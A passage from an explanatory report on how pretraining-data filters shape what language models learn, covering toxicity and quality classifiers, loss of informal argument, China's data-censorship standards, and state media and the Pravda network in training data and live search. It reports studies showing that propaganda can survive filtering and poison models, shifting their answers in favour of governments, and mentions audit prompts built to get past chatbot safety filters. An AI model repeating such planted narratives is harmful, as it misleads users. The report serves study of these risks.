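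Classifiers also remove very little. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment, all three removed less than 1% of each group's mentions, and Perspective removed just over 0.1%. A developer who worries about bias but wants to exclude the worst abuse can therefore use a classifier with a high threshold and lose much less than with the C4 word list. Earlier research cited in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* found that toxicity filtering reduces unsafe output but also lowers benchmark performance somewhat.

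Low removal rates also mean that filters miss a lot. In the June 2026 audit, MD-Judge checked about 257,000 sentences that all four filters had passed and flagged 2,948 for toxic content or harmful depictions of groups. Some of those verdicts are surely wrong, given how often the annotators disagreed with the guardrails. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implied hatred, which readers recognise only with the right background knowledge. It also performs poorly across languages, scoring an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

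Developers can correct some of the bias. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) describes a classifier trained to recognise toxic sentences while being discouraged from using signs of African American English. This training substantially reduced how often the classifier wrongly flagged the dialect, with very little loss in the detection of hate speech.

People who quote abuse to answer it may be harder to protect. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* warns that writers can use quotation to disguise what they mean, and that some people use replies to harass opponents. A filter that always allowed quoted insults would keep the library reader's complaint, but it would also keep a post that repeats a slur twenty times while pretending to object to it.

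## What filtering does to opinion, dispute and political dissent

Several of the filters described so far work against common ways of arguing. One lowers the score of text that uses "I" and "you", another raises the score of text about school subjects, and word lists delete a whole page if a comment on it contains a swear word. Filters may therefore remove argument from training collections. Testing this means sorting a large collection into kinds of text, running a filter, and counting what is left of each kind.

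### Topics and formats before and after filtering

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) uses WebOrganizer, a tool that gives every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is what a page is about, such as politics or religion, and the format is its style and setting, such as a news article or a comment section. A large Llama model labelled a sample of pages, and small classifiers learned to copy its labels. The classifiers matched Llama on 92 to 94% of the pages where Llama was confident, but the paper doesn't report how often people would agree with Llama's labels.

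The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers each selected the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens from 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already been cleaned by rules and deduplicated.

| Kind of text | Share before | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Share after DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | | |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
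| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| *Formats* | | | |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

WebOrganizer's politics topic includes social issues, lawmaking, protest and activism, so the column against the library closure would probably belong there. The column's format would be nonfiction writing, which includes editorials and essays as well as memoirs and obituaries. The quarrel below the column would count as a comment section, a category that also includes discussion forums.

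People argue mostly in four of these formats: blogs, comment sections, nonfiction writing and question-and-answer forums. Together they made up 39% of the text before filtering. FineWeb-Edu's classifier reduced that share slightly, to 36%, and DCLM's raised it by about a third, to 52%, so it is wrong to say that these two filters generally strip out argument.

Filtering can affect subject and register in opposite ways. Both classifiers raised the share of politics, but FineWeb-Edu's also nearly halved the share of comment sections and doubled that of nonfiction writing. It therefore seems to favor political writing by professionals over political talk among readers. The school newspapers showed a similar split on a smaller scale. Student opinion pieces gained points for being about a presidential election and lost some for using "I".

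A filter can discard most of one kind of text and still increase that kind's share of the data. Each classifier kept 15% of the text overall, so the percentage it kept of any one kind is 15% times that kind's share after filtering, divided by its share before. DCLM's classifier increased the shares of political text and comment sections but kept only about 24% of the former and 22% of the latter. FineWeb-Edu's kept 16% of the political text and 8% of the comment sections.

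These labels describe where a text appeared, not whether it argues for anything. A personal blog may be about a holiday, and much of the extra nonfiction writing that FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept may be essays on history, so the figures don't rule out a low score for the library column. The experiment also started late in the pipeline, after rules about short lines and repetition may already have removed many comment threads. Penedo and colleagues filtered the published FineWeb-Edu collection more strictly than the experiment did, so comments may be even more underrepresented there.

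### How much of the benchmark gain comes from the mix

A classifier can raise benchmark scores by changing the mix of topics and formats, or by choosing better pages within each. To separate the two effects, Wettig and colleagues copied each classifier's mix but filled it with randomly chosen pages. If comment sections made up 12.4% of DCLM's selection, for example, they made up the same share of the copy but were picked at random. They trained a model with about 1.4 billion parameters on each version and tested it on nine sets of questions. They also measured perplexity (lower is better) on held-out text from the original collection.

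| Training text | Average score | Perplexity on the original collection |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the original collection | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's mix, random pages | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu's own selection | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| DCLM's mix, random pages | 52.8 | 12.5 |
| DCLM's own selection | 55.1 | 14.0 |

The mix of subjects and formats alone produced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain but only 35% of DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore seems to help mainly by choosing subjects and formats, while DCLM's depends more on which pages it picks within each category. The percentages are rough, because each is a ratio of two small differences and they appear to come from a single training run for each version.

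The perplexity figures are more relevant to how filtering affects argument. Copying the classifiers' mix of categories made the models only slightly worse at predicting the original collection. Most of the decline came when the classifiers chose the individual pages, so the pages they keep in a category must differ a good deal from typical pages in it. Comment sections make up a larger share of DCLM's selection than of the web, but they are not a fair sample of arguments online. The classifier learned from forum explanations and assistant data, so it may well have kept the threads that read most like helpful answers, although nobody has checked.

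### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Even when plenty of political text survives filtering, it can lean to one side. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured this lean in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), which they revised in 2026 with newer models. They drew random documents from four pretraining collections, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two open language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

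| Collection | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3, the main Olmo 3 collection | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3, a more filtered collection for the end of Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |

"Left" and "right" have their American meanings here. The labelling prompt defines "left" as Democratic or progressive viewpoints and "right" as Republican or conservative ones. The neutral group includes non-political text, such as recipes, as well as centrist editorials.

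On news articles that people had already rated, the two models found 75% of the right-leaning pieces but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so they probably undercount the left. Errors on neutral documents are a bigger worry. Neutral documents make up about 95% of each collection, so mislabelling 1% of them would add almost a percentage point to totals of only 1.4 to 4.5%. Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from news outlets with a known lean, and left-leaning outlets again dominated. That check is only partly independent, because it covered only documents that the models had already labelled left or right, and 74 of the 94 outlets on the list lean left. The direction of the imbalance is probably right, but the ratios are less certain.

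Ceron and colleagues then compared the collections with the models trained on them. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they calculated a stance for the collection:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 70 documents in the training data support a policy and 30 oppose it, the data's stance is 0.4. Each model's stance on the same issues comes from its responses to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each presented 2,160 times in varied wordings. Across seven pairs of a model and its training data, the two stances had an average correlation of 0.88. Three pairs involve post-training data, and the four pretraining pairs alone average 0.84. The weakest correlation, for a model trained on The Pile, was 0.66 and could be due to chance, since each correlation rests on only eight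 issues.

The study includes no unfiltered crawl, so it can't show that filters make collections left-leaning, or that filtering makes models left-leaning as a result.

Dolma 3's ratio of 1.77 could come from a web with the same ratio and a filter that passes left-leaning and right-leaning documents at the same rate. It could also come from a balanced web and a filter that passes left-leaning documents 1.77 times as often as right-leaning ones, or from a web with a ratio of 3 and a filter that favours the right.

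The correlation does not help to choose between these possibilities. It shows that a model tends to be most favourable on the issues where its training collection is most favourable. But it compares each model with text that developers had already filtered, so it could be just as high whether the filter had shifted the collection's stances or left them alone. The four collections' stances also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so each model would match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause.

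They conclude that filtering and curation have a limited effect on political content. All the collections lean the same way on each issue, though The Pile and RefinedWeb, which they consider the least curated, differ from the two Olmo collections in the strength of that lean on foreign and economic policy. The less curated collections also have the higher left-to-right ratios, the opposite of what one would expect if heavier filtering created the lean. But the collections differ in their sources and dates as well as their filters, and comparing them would not show any effect that all their filters share.

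A filter that ignores opinion could still change the balance between left- and right-leaning documents by changing the mix of subjects. Right-leaning documents in the sample dealt more often with Christianity, taxation and gun laws, and left-leaning ones with minority rights, renewable energy and gender equality. FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the share of documents about religion by 70% and nearly quadrupled the share about science and technology. Either change might shift the political balance, but finding out in which direction would require running the labelling models on the data before and after filtering.

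### Dissent removed by rule

Any effect these filters have on political dissent is a by-product of rules about something else. None of the four pretraining filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, for example, screens for political speech. In China, by contrast, national standards call for developers to remove some political speech.

Two of these standards took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation of the more general one, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. China's market regulator issued both, and SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) sets out the requirements for training data in more detail. Together they describe this procedure:

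1. Before collecting text from a source, the developer checks a random sample. A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the developer must not collect from it.
2. After collection, the developer samples each source again and must not train on any that exceeds the same 5% limit.
3. The developer filters all the remaining data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
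4. An assessor checks at least 4,000 items by hand, of which 96% must be clean, and at least 10% of the data with software, of which 98% must be clean.

"Illegal and unhealthy information" means text with any of 29 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, harming the national image, undermining social stability, terrorism and pornography. The other 21 cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and harm to people's rights, including privacy. A source can therefore fail for nonpolitical reasons.

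The political categories concern what a text says and what effect it might have, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. False and harmful information has a separate category, which implies that a text can harm the national image without being false. A report on corruption could fail even if it were well documented. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a translation of a 2024 draft of the training-data standard, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that shows China in an unflattering light.

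The general standard's assessment guidance calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight "core values" risks. It also calls for updates at least once a week, so a newly sensitive topic could be added within days. Like the C4 word list, a keyword search can't distinguish text advocating separatism from text rebutting it, although the training-data standard also calls for classifiers and a library of ambiguous terms.

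The 5% rule also removes acceptable articles, because it applies to whole sources. If 60 of a small political magazine's 1,000 articles contain banned content, the magazine fails at 6% and the developer loses the other 940 too. A large portal could have 3,000 such articles out of 100,000 and pass at 3%, and the developer would then filter out only those 3,000. Publications that specialise in politics are the most likely to disappear completely from the data, along with their reporting on other subjects.

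Another rule lowers the share of outside opinion without deleting anything. Developers who use foreign data must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, and the training-data standard applies this to each training batch. Neither the rule nor the standard defines a reasonable proportion. CSET's translator notes that the Chinese word for "foreign" covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so foreign data includes much of the Chinese-language writing published outside mainland censorship.

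Both documents are recommended standards, and it is unclear how strictly developers follow them. CSET doubts that the more demanding parts are enforceable in such a competitive industry. But the standards are backed by binding rules from 2023, which *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes. These rules require companies to uphold "core socialist values", ensure that their training data are lawful, and pass a security assessment before releasing a public service that could shape opinion.

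### Evidence that the Chinese rules affect pretraining data

The best direct sign that enforcement affects training data comes from the Chinese internet regulator. In a report on a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the regulator said that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for web crawling. The quoted passage does not identify those sources or say how much text BaiChuan gave up. No public study seems to compare a Chinese pretraining collection before and after the rules.

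Most of the evidence concerns finished models, whose behaviour also depends on post-training. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, a hundred times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four models from Chinese developers refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions.

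To find out whether training data explained the gap, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. Decades of censorship have removed some subjects from the Chinese-language web, so a model that had absorbed those omissions should have more trouble in Chinese. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese developers and developers elsewhere. Omissions from the Chinese-language web therefore can't explain all the refusals.

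That test does not rule out an effect of the developers' own filters. The standards call for keyword lists and classifiers in every language a developer uses, and a company that removed the same subjects from its Chinese and English data would produce similar gaps in both languages. Of the four Chinese models Pan and Xu tested, ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate, and it came out before the 2023 rules took effect. This fits an effect of regulation, but one model is weak evidence, and because the rules cover both data and output, the result can't separate the effects of the two.

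How a model fails may be more informative. A model that refuses questions about a dissident but answers others has to recognise the subject, and developers usually teach refusals in post-training. A model whose training data never mentioned the dissident would be more likely to give a made-up answer. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. That answer could be the result of missing data, a weak model or training to evade. Completely inaccurate answers made up about 8 to 22% of the Chinese models' responses and 6 to 10% of the other models'.

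*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found signs of censorship in every model it evaluated. Gaps in Chinese-language web text may also affect models built outside China, since every developer who trains on that text inherits them. Comparing a model before and after post-training would more clearly separate the effects of pretraining data from those of post-training.

The standards are therefore good evidence of what the Chinese government wants developers to remove from pretraining data. It is unknown how much dissent developers have removed or what difference this made.

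### Young's argument about dispassionate speech

A filter with no political purpose can still exclude people by favoring a particular style. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young made a general form of this argument about how citizens deliberate in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). She distinguished external exclusion, in which people are kept out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, in which they take part but others dismiss what they say because of how they say it.

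Young argued that norms of good deliberation often cause internal exclusion. People expect a serious speaker to be articulate, calm and orderly, and to move from general premises to a conclusion. In her view, these expectations match the habits of educated, middle-class people, especially white men, even though they look neutral. Listeners take anger or hesitation as a sign that a speaker lacks reasons, and dismiss a personal story as an anecdote. People who speak in other ways have less influence, even if their reasons are equally good.

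Young wanted listeners to recognise other forms of communication alongside argument, including rhetoric and storytelling, partly because these can supply reasons that formal argument leaves out. Suppose a woman writes under the library column that she applied for forty jobs on the library's computers because she had none at home. She states no premise and draws no conclusion, but she has told the council something relevant about who uses the building, which a reader who has always owned a computer might not have thought of. Young accepted that stories and rhetoric can manipulate people, but pointed out that calm argument can too.

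Her distinction partly breaks down when applied to filters. People at a public meeting who ignore the woman's story have still heard it, and one of them may change his mind later. A classifier that gives her page a low score for its style keeps it out of the collection altogether, so a judgement about register has the same effect as barring her from the meeting.

Several measurements support this reading. Rewording rejected pages in the style of Wikipedia got some of them past the educational classifiers, and the GPT-3 filter gave low scores to exam essays that drew on personal experience. FineWeb-Edu's classifier cut the share of comment sections by nearly half and the share of pages about social life (family, friends and community) by almost three-quarters.

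### The reply, and what the measurements decide

A developer could reply that this overstates how much filters reflect anyone's taste. Most of what filters remove is advertising and broken pages, which contain no reasoning, and developers choose one filter over another because it leads to better models.

The point about junk is probably right for the pipeline as a whole. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, rules and duplicate removal did most of the discarding, and much of what they removed was repetition, boilerplate and text in other languages. The point is weaker for the quality classifiers themselves. The share of text in WebOrganizer's formats for product pages, spam, lists of links, organisations' announcements and truncated pages fell from 26% to 13% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and to 7% with DCLM's, so both classifiers clearly select against these formats.

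But a filter that keeps only 15% of a collection must also remove a lot of other text. Of the 170 billion tokens that each classifier discarded, those five formats account for 28% with FineWeb-Edu and 29% with DCLM. Blogs, comment sections, nonfiction writing and question-and-answer forums account for 39% and 36% respectively. So at this stage, each quality classifier discards more text from places where people argue than from adverts and broken pages. Some of the discarded blogs are surely dull or badly written, and the labels don't show how many contained an argument worth keeping.

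Developers do choose filters that produce better models, but it does not follow that better scores require fewer disputes in the training data. DCLM's selection had nearly three times FineWeb-Edu's share of comment sections, and the model trained on it scored slightly higher, 55.1 against 54.2.

Wettig and colleagues also trained 512 tiny models on different mixes of text to predict which mix would do best on each of two tests. The predicted best mix for MMLU, an academic exam, kept comment sections at about their original share and slightly raised the share of personal blogs. The predicted best mix for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, cut comment sections to 4.8% of the text and raised tutorials to 20.2%.

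A data mix designed for both MMLU and HellaSwag had 6.2% comment sections and 4.5% nonfiction writing, both below their original shares. Wettig and colleagues got their best results when they used this mix and let a classifier choose the pages within it, scoring 56.2 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 56.1 with DCLM's. A developer who cares only about these scores has a reason to replace essays with how-to guides. But neither test measures how well a model weighs an argument or answers an objection, so they can't show whether the missing essays would have helped with that.

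Each side is partly right. Young's argument describes FineWeb-Edu's classifier fairly well, but the results for DCLM's classifier show that a filter can score well without cutting the share of informal discussion. Neither set of results measures Young's main concern, which is whether equally good reasons fare worse when expressed in some people's way of speaking. WebOrganizer does not rate reasoning, and the rewording experiment used random web pages, most of which probably contain no argument. A direct test would take arguments that people had rated for soundness, write each one as a calm essay, an angry comment and a personal story giving the same reasons, and compare how often each version passes. This would cost very little, since the classifiers are public and a language model could write the versions for people to check.

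## Propaganda and unreliable news that pass the filters

A filter that gives high scores to formal writing also helps people who mislead in that style. Press officers, lobbyists and state news agencies write clean, well-organised prose as part of their work. The GPT-3 filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores.

### Two passages about a library

Suppose two people write about the plan to close the town library. The first works for a group that wants the building sold:

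> Public libraries have served communities since the nineteenth century, but patterns of use are changing. Visits to the Central Library fell by 38% between 2019 and 2020, and experts agree that most residents now find information online. Closing the building would allow the council to invest in modern services that benefit the whole community.

The second is a reader commenting on a local website:

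> ok I stood outside on saturday and counted. 212 people. the council only counts monday to friday so you can't say nobody uses it. nobody, my ass. and visits fell in 2020 because it was SHUT for five months!! count all seven days in a normal year and then we can talk about closing it

Even if every figure in both passages is accurate, the first is misleading because it leaves out the five months of closure that explain the fall in visits. It also cites experts without naming any. The second is rude and badly punctuated, but it points out two real faults in the council's case and draws a modest conclusion from them.

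The table illustrates how each kind of filter would probably respond to these passages, based on how the filters work. Nobody has run the filters on these passages.

| Filter | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on length, capitals and punctuation | Passes | Passes |
| C4 word list | Passes | Fails because of "ass", along with the rest of its page |
| Toxicity classifier | Very low score | Higher score, because of the same word |
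| Likeness to Wikipedia, books and news | Gains from formal vocabulary | Loses from "I", "you", "we" and chatty wording |
| Likeness to assistant answers and forum explanations | Gains from a calm, explanatory tone | Hard to predict, since it is direct but quarrelsome |
| FineWeb-Edu's educational value | A point or two, for coherence and a little history | Probably no points |

The rules in the first row are from *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), a report on an open model for European languages. They include a minimum of 50 words, which both passages just exceed. Neither passage would probably reach FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3. No filter in the table detects the missing months of closure or the uncounted Saturdays.

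An honest press release would score as well as the misleading one, and crude writing would score badly whether or not it was true. Whether filtering helps propaganda therefore depends on whether propaganda is polished more often than honest argument is. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that a filter passes 60% of polished pages and 20% of rough ones, and that 90% of propaganda is polished but only half of honest argument is. The filter then passes 56% of the propaganda and 40% of the honest argument, so the ratio of propaganda to honest argument rises by 40%. No study seems to have measured the real percentages. Polish is also easy to add, as the experiment with Wikipedia-style rewording showed.

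### State media in filtered collections

State media are news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for state media pages and found 118 million articles. All had survived cleaning rules and the removal of duplicates, but neither collection uses a classifier for educational value, so the articles did not have to pass that stricter kind of filter.

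State media, including both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and outlets under a government's editorial control such as Russia's RT, made up only 0.36% of FineWeb's English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. But the share of those pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. It had been about 60% until mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. Li, Haider and colleagues think that the independent outlets had started to block web crawlers, while controlled outlets mostly had not. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) similarly warns that uneven blocking by news sites may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised content. If so, some of the imbalance arises before any filter runs.

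The size of the rise depends partly on which year's labels are used. Li, Haider and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 label to every year. The American agency behind Voice of America is labeled as controlled in 2025, but was labeled as independent until then. With labels from 2022, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages.

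| Language | State media's share of FineWeb-2 pages | Controlled outlets' share of those |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

In a case study of Russia and Ukraine, Li, Haider and colleagues analysed about 216,000 English-language articles from controlled Russian outlets and about 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian side states that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", and the Ukrainian side that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". The two statements have the same register and nearly the same vocabulary, so a classifier that counts words is unlikely to favour either. The Russian articles would probably still far outnumber the Ukrainian ones after filtering.

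Searching by web address misses state-written text that other sites republish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, therefore searched for matching wording. They started with about 531,000 articles that Chinese newspapers had published from government scripts, and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They call this material state-coordinated media and avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it as a political weapon.

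They compared these articles with 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a cleaned collection derived from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it and an article shared enough five-word sequences for human readers to generally suspect copying. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%.

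Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. That may explain much of the difference from FineWeb-2, where Li, Haider and colleagues traced 0.2% of Chinese pages to state outlets' own web addresses. However, the two studies used different collections and definitions. Some matching pages may also quote a scripted article to criticise it.

Neither study counted state media both before and after filtering. Their results show that a lot of it gets through, but not whether filters raise or lower its share.

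### The effect of state-coordinated text on models

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that commercial models had memorised state-coordinated text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from this text. The models reproduced the second half, or something close to it, for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, so they had probably seen the state-coordinated text in training.

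Unlike Ceron and colleagues, who could report only a correlation, Waight and colleagues tested for a causal effect by changing the training data:

1. They took Llama 2 13B, a small open model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version got scripted news, one got unscripted news from state-controlled papers on similar topics, and one got other Chinese text from CulturaX.
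2. They gave every version the same English post-training, and did the same with the original model for comparison.
3. They asked each version 144 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China's government. A result of 50% would mean no change.

After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When Waight and colleagues asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on CulturaX text answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

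The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The experiment also probably overstates the effect of the same text in ordinary pretraining, because every new document in the scripted version was state-written, compared with about one in 61 in CulturaX, and models tend to be influenced most by what they see last. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. The experiment is still good evidence that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and that it does so more than Chinese text in general.

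If commercial models have learned from such text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers so that raters could not tell them apart by language, and had nine research assistants compare them. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When another language model judged the answers, the figures for four commercial models ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users produced a similar pattern.

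This gap has other possible causes. People who write in Chinese may view China's government more favourably than people who write in English do, even without a script, and post-training may work differently in each language. To see whether media control matters more widely, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models were more favourable to the government in the country's own language, relative to English. That is also a correlation, and Waight and colleagues don't consider any one of their studies decisive. Most of the models they tested are now old, but they repeated the memorisation and language comparisons with the newest models available at publication and found the same patterns.

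### The Pravda network and live search

Much of the public concern about propaganda in AI involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network republishes articles from other sources, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, rather than writing its own. Researchers suspect that the network is really aimed at chatbots.

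A Pravda article can influence a chatbot's answer in two ways. The model may have learned from it in pretraining, or the chatbot may find it through a live web search. Pretraining filters affect only the first route. A developer can block a site from live search at once, but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned.

The best-known audit comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims 48% of the time and gave no clear response 18% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously In Popular Chatbots*.

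Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They ran each of 13 prompts several times on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing the full set. They also accuse it of counting claims that chatbots had flagged as false, which is hard to reconcile with the separate category for debunks.

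Alyukov and colleagues also dispute the cause, attributing chatbots' citations of Pravda sites to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. Every citation they found came in response to a narrow prompt about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, and none in response to a widely debunked claim. On this view, a chatbot cites Pravda because it has found nothing better, and the network has not changed the model. But flooding the web would work best on those subjects, so a data void doesn't rule out manipulation. The researchers reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin articles in bulk instead of concentrating on neglected topics.

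Citations of Pravda are evidence about live search, not about training. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while Copilot produced nearly all the citations of Pravda. The false answers without a Pravda link could have come from pretraining, other search results or the model's own invention, and the study provides no way to tell which. NewsGuard's summary also mostly concerns "retrieved data", so neither audit measures what models learned from Pravda in pretraining.

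The gap between 33% and 5% probably reflects the choice of prompts as well as the chatbots tested, and the 5% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 13 prompts. Both audits are more than a year old, and companies have since replaced the chatbots tested. The University of Technology Sydney found no Pravda citations in an informal retest in November 2025 (UTS, 2025).

State media can influence a model's answers when the model retrieves it. Li, Haider and colleagues gave four older models articles from different countries' outlets and asked who owned disputed territories. In half of the 16 set-ups, the models agreed with Wikipedia less often than they did without any articles, and they agreed more often in only two. The study used Wikipedia as the answer key, so these results measure departure from Wikipedia more than error. Even a perfect pretraining filter would not prevent this effect.

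### Pravda pages in training data

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for the network. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), it reports that the archive held 37 pages from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of a monthly crawl, which has about 2 billion pages. DFRLab predicts that the network's content will "almost certainly" skew future models on Russian foreign policy, but it could not test this. The largest suitable open model, Llama 3.1 405B, has a training cut-off of December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

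DFRLab tested older propaganda by giving the model the start of an article and checking whether it could continue. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023, so at least one copy had evidently survived Meta's filters. The model could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, but the model may also have trained on them without memorising them, since models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly repeated text. Reproducing the RT article also does not mean that the model would endorse its claims.

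Only one comparison seems to address whether quality filters favour such pages, and it is weak. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, searched Nemotron-CC for a list of Pravda-related sites and found 30 documents per million in its high-quality part and 2 per million in its low-quality part. But the same list matched almost 880,000 documents in Common Crawl for 2020, years before the English-language site began to grow. The list probably includes ordinary newspapers, since "Pravda" means "truth" and is a common newspaper name in Slavic languages. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the Common Crawl documents as hardcore propaganda. The result may show only that the classifiers rate professional news highly.

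Pravda pages might also influence the filters. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources, and some quality classifiers take their examples of good text from pages that Wikipedia cites. But a few such links would hardly change a classifier trained on a large collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues concluded in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) that deliberate propaganda can survive filtering and affect the models trained on it.

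### Filters aimed at propaganda

No developer appears to have documented a pretraining filter that detects propaganda or deceptive rhetoric from the way a text is argued. The closest documented example is the filter for TildeOpen, which removes propaganda by source and topic. Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde believe they were the first to filter training data for state propaganda.

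Tilde first blocks websites known for disinformation, in every language. The list includes the Pravda network and outlets sanctioned by the European Union, which Tilde believes it is legally required to block. It then sorts the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deletes the groups whose keywords relate to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

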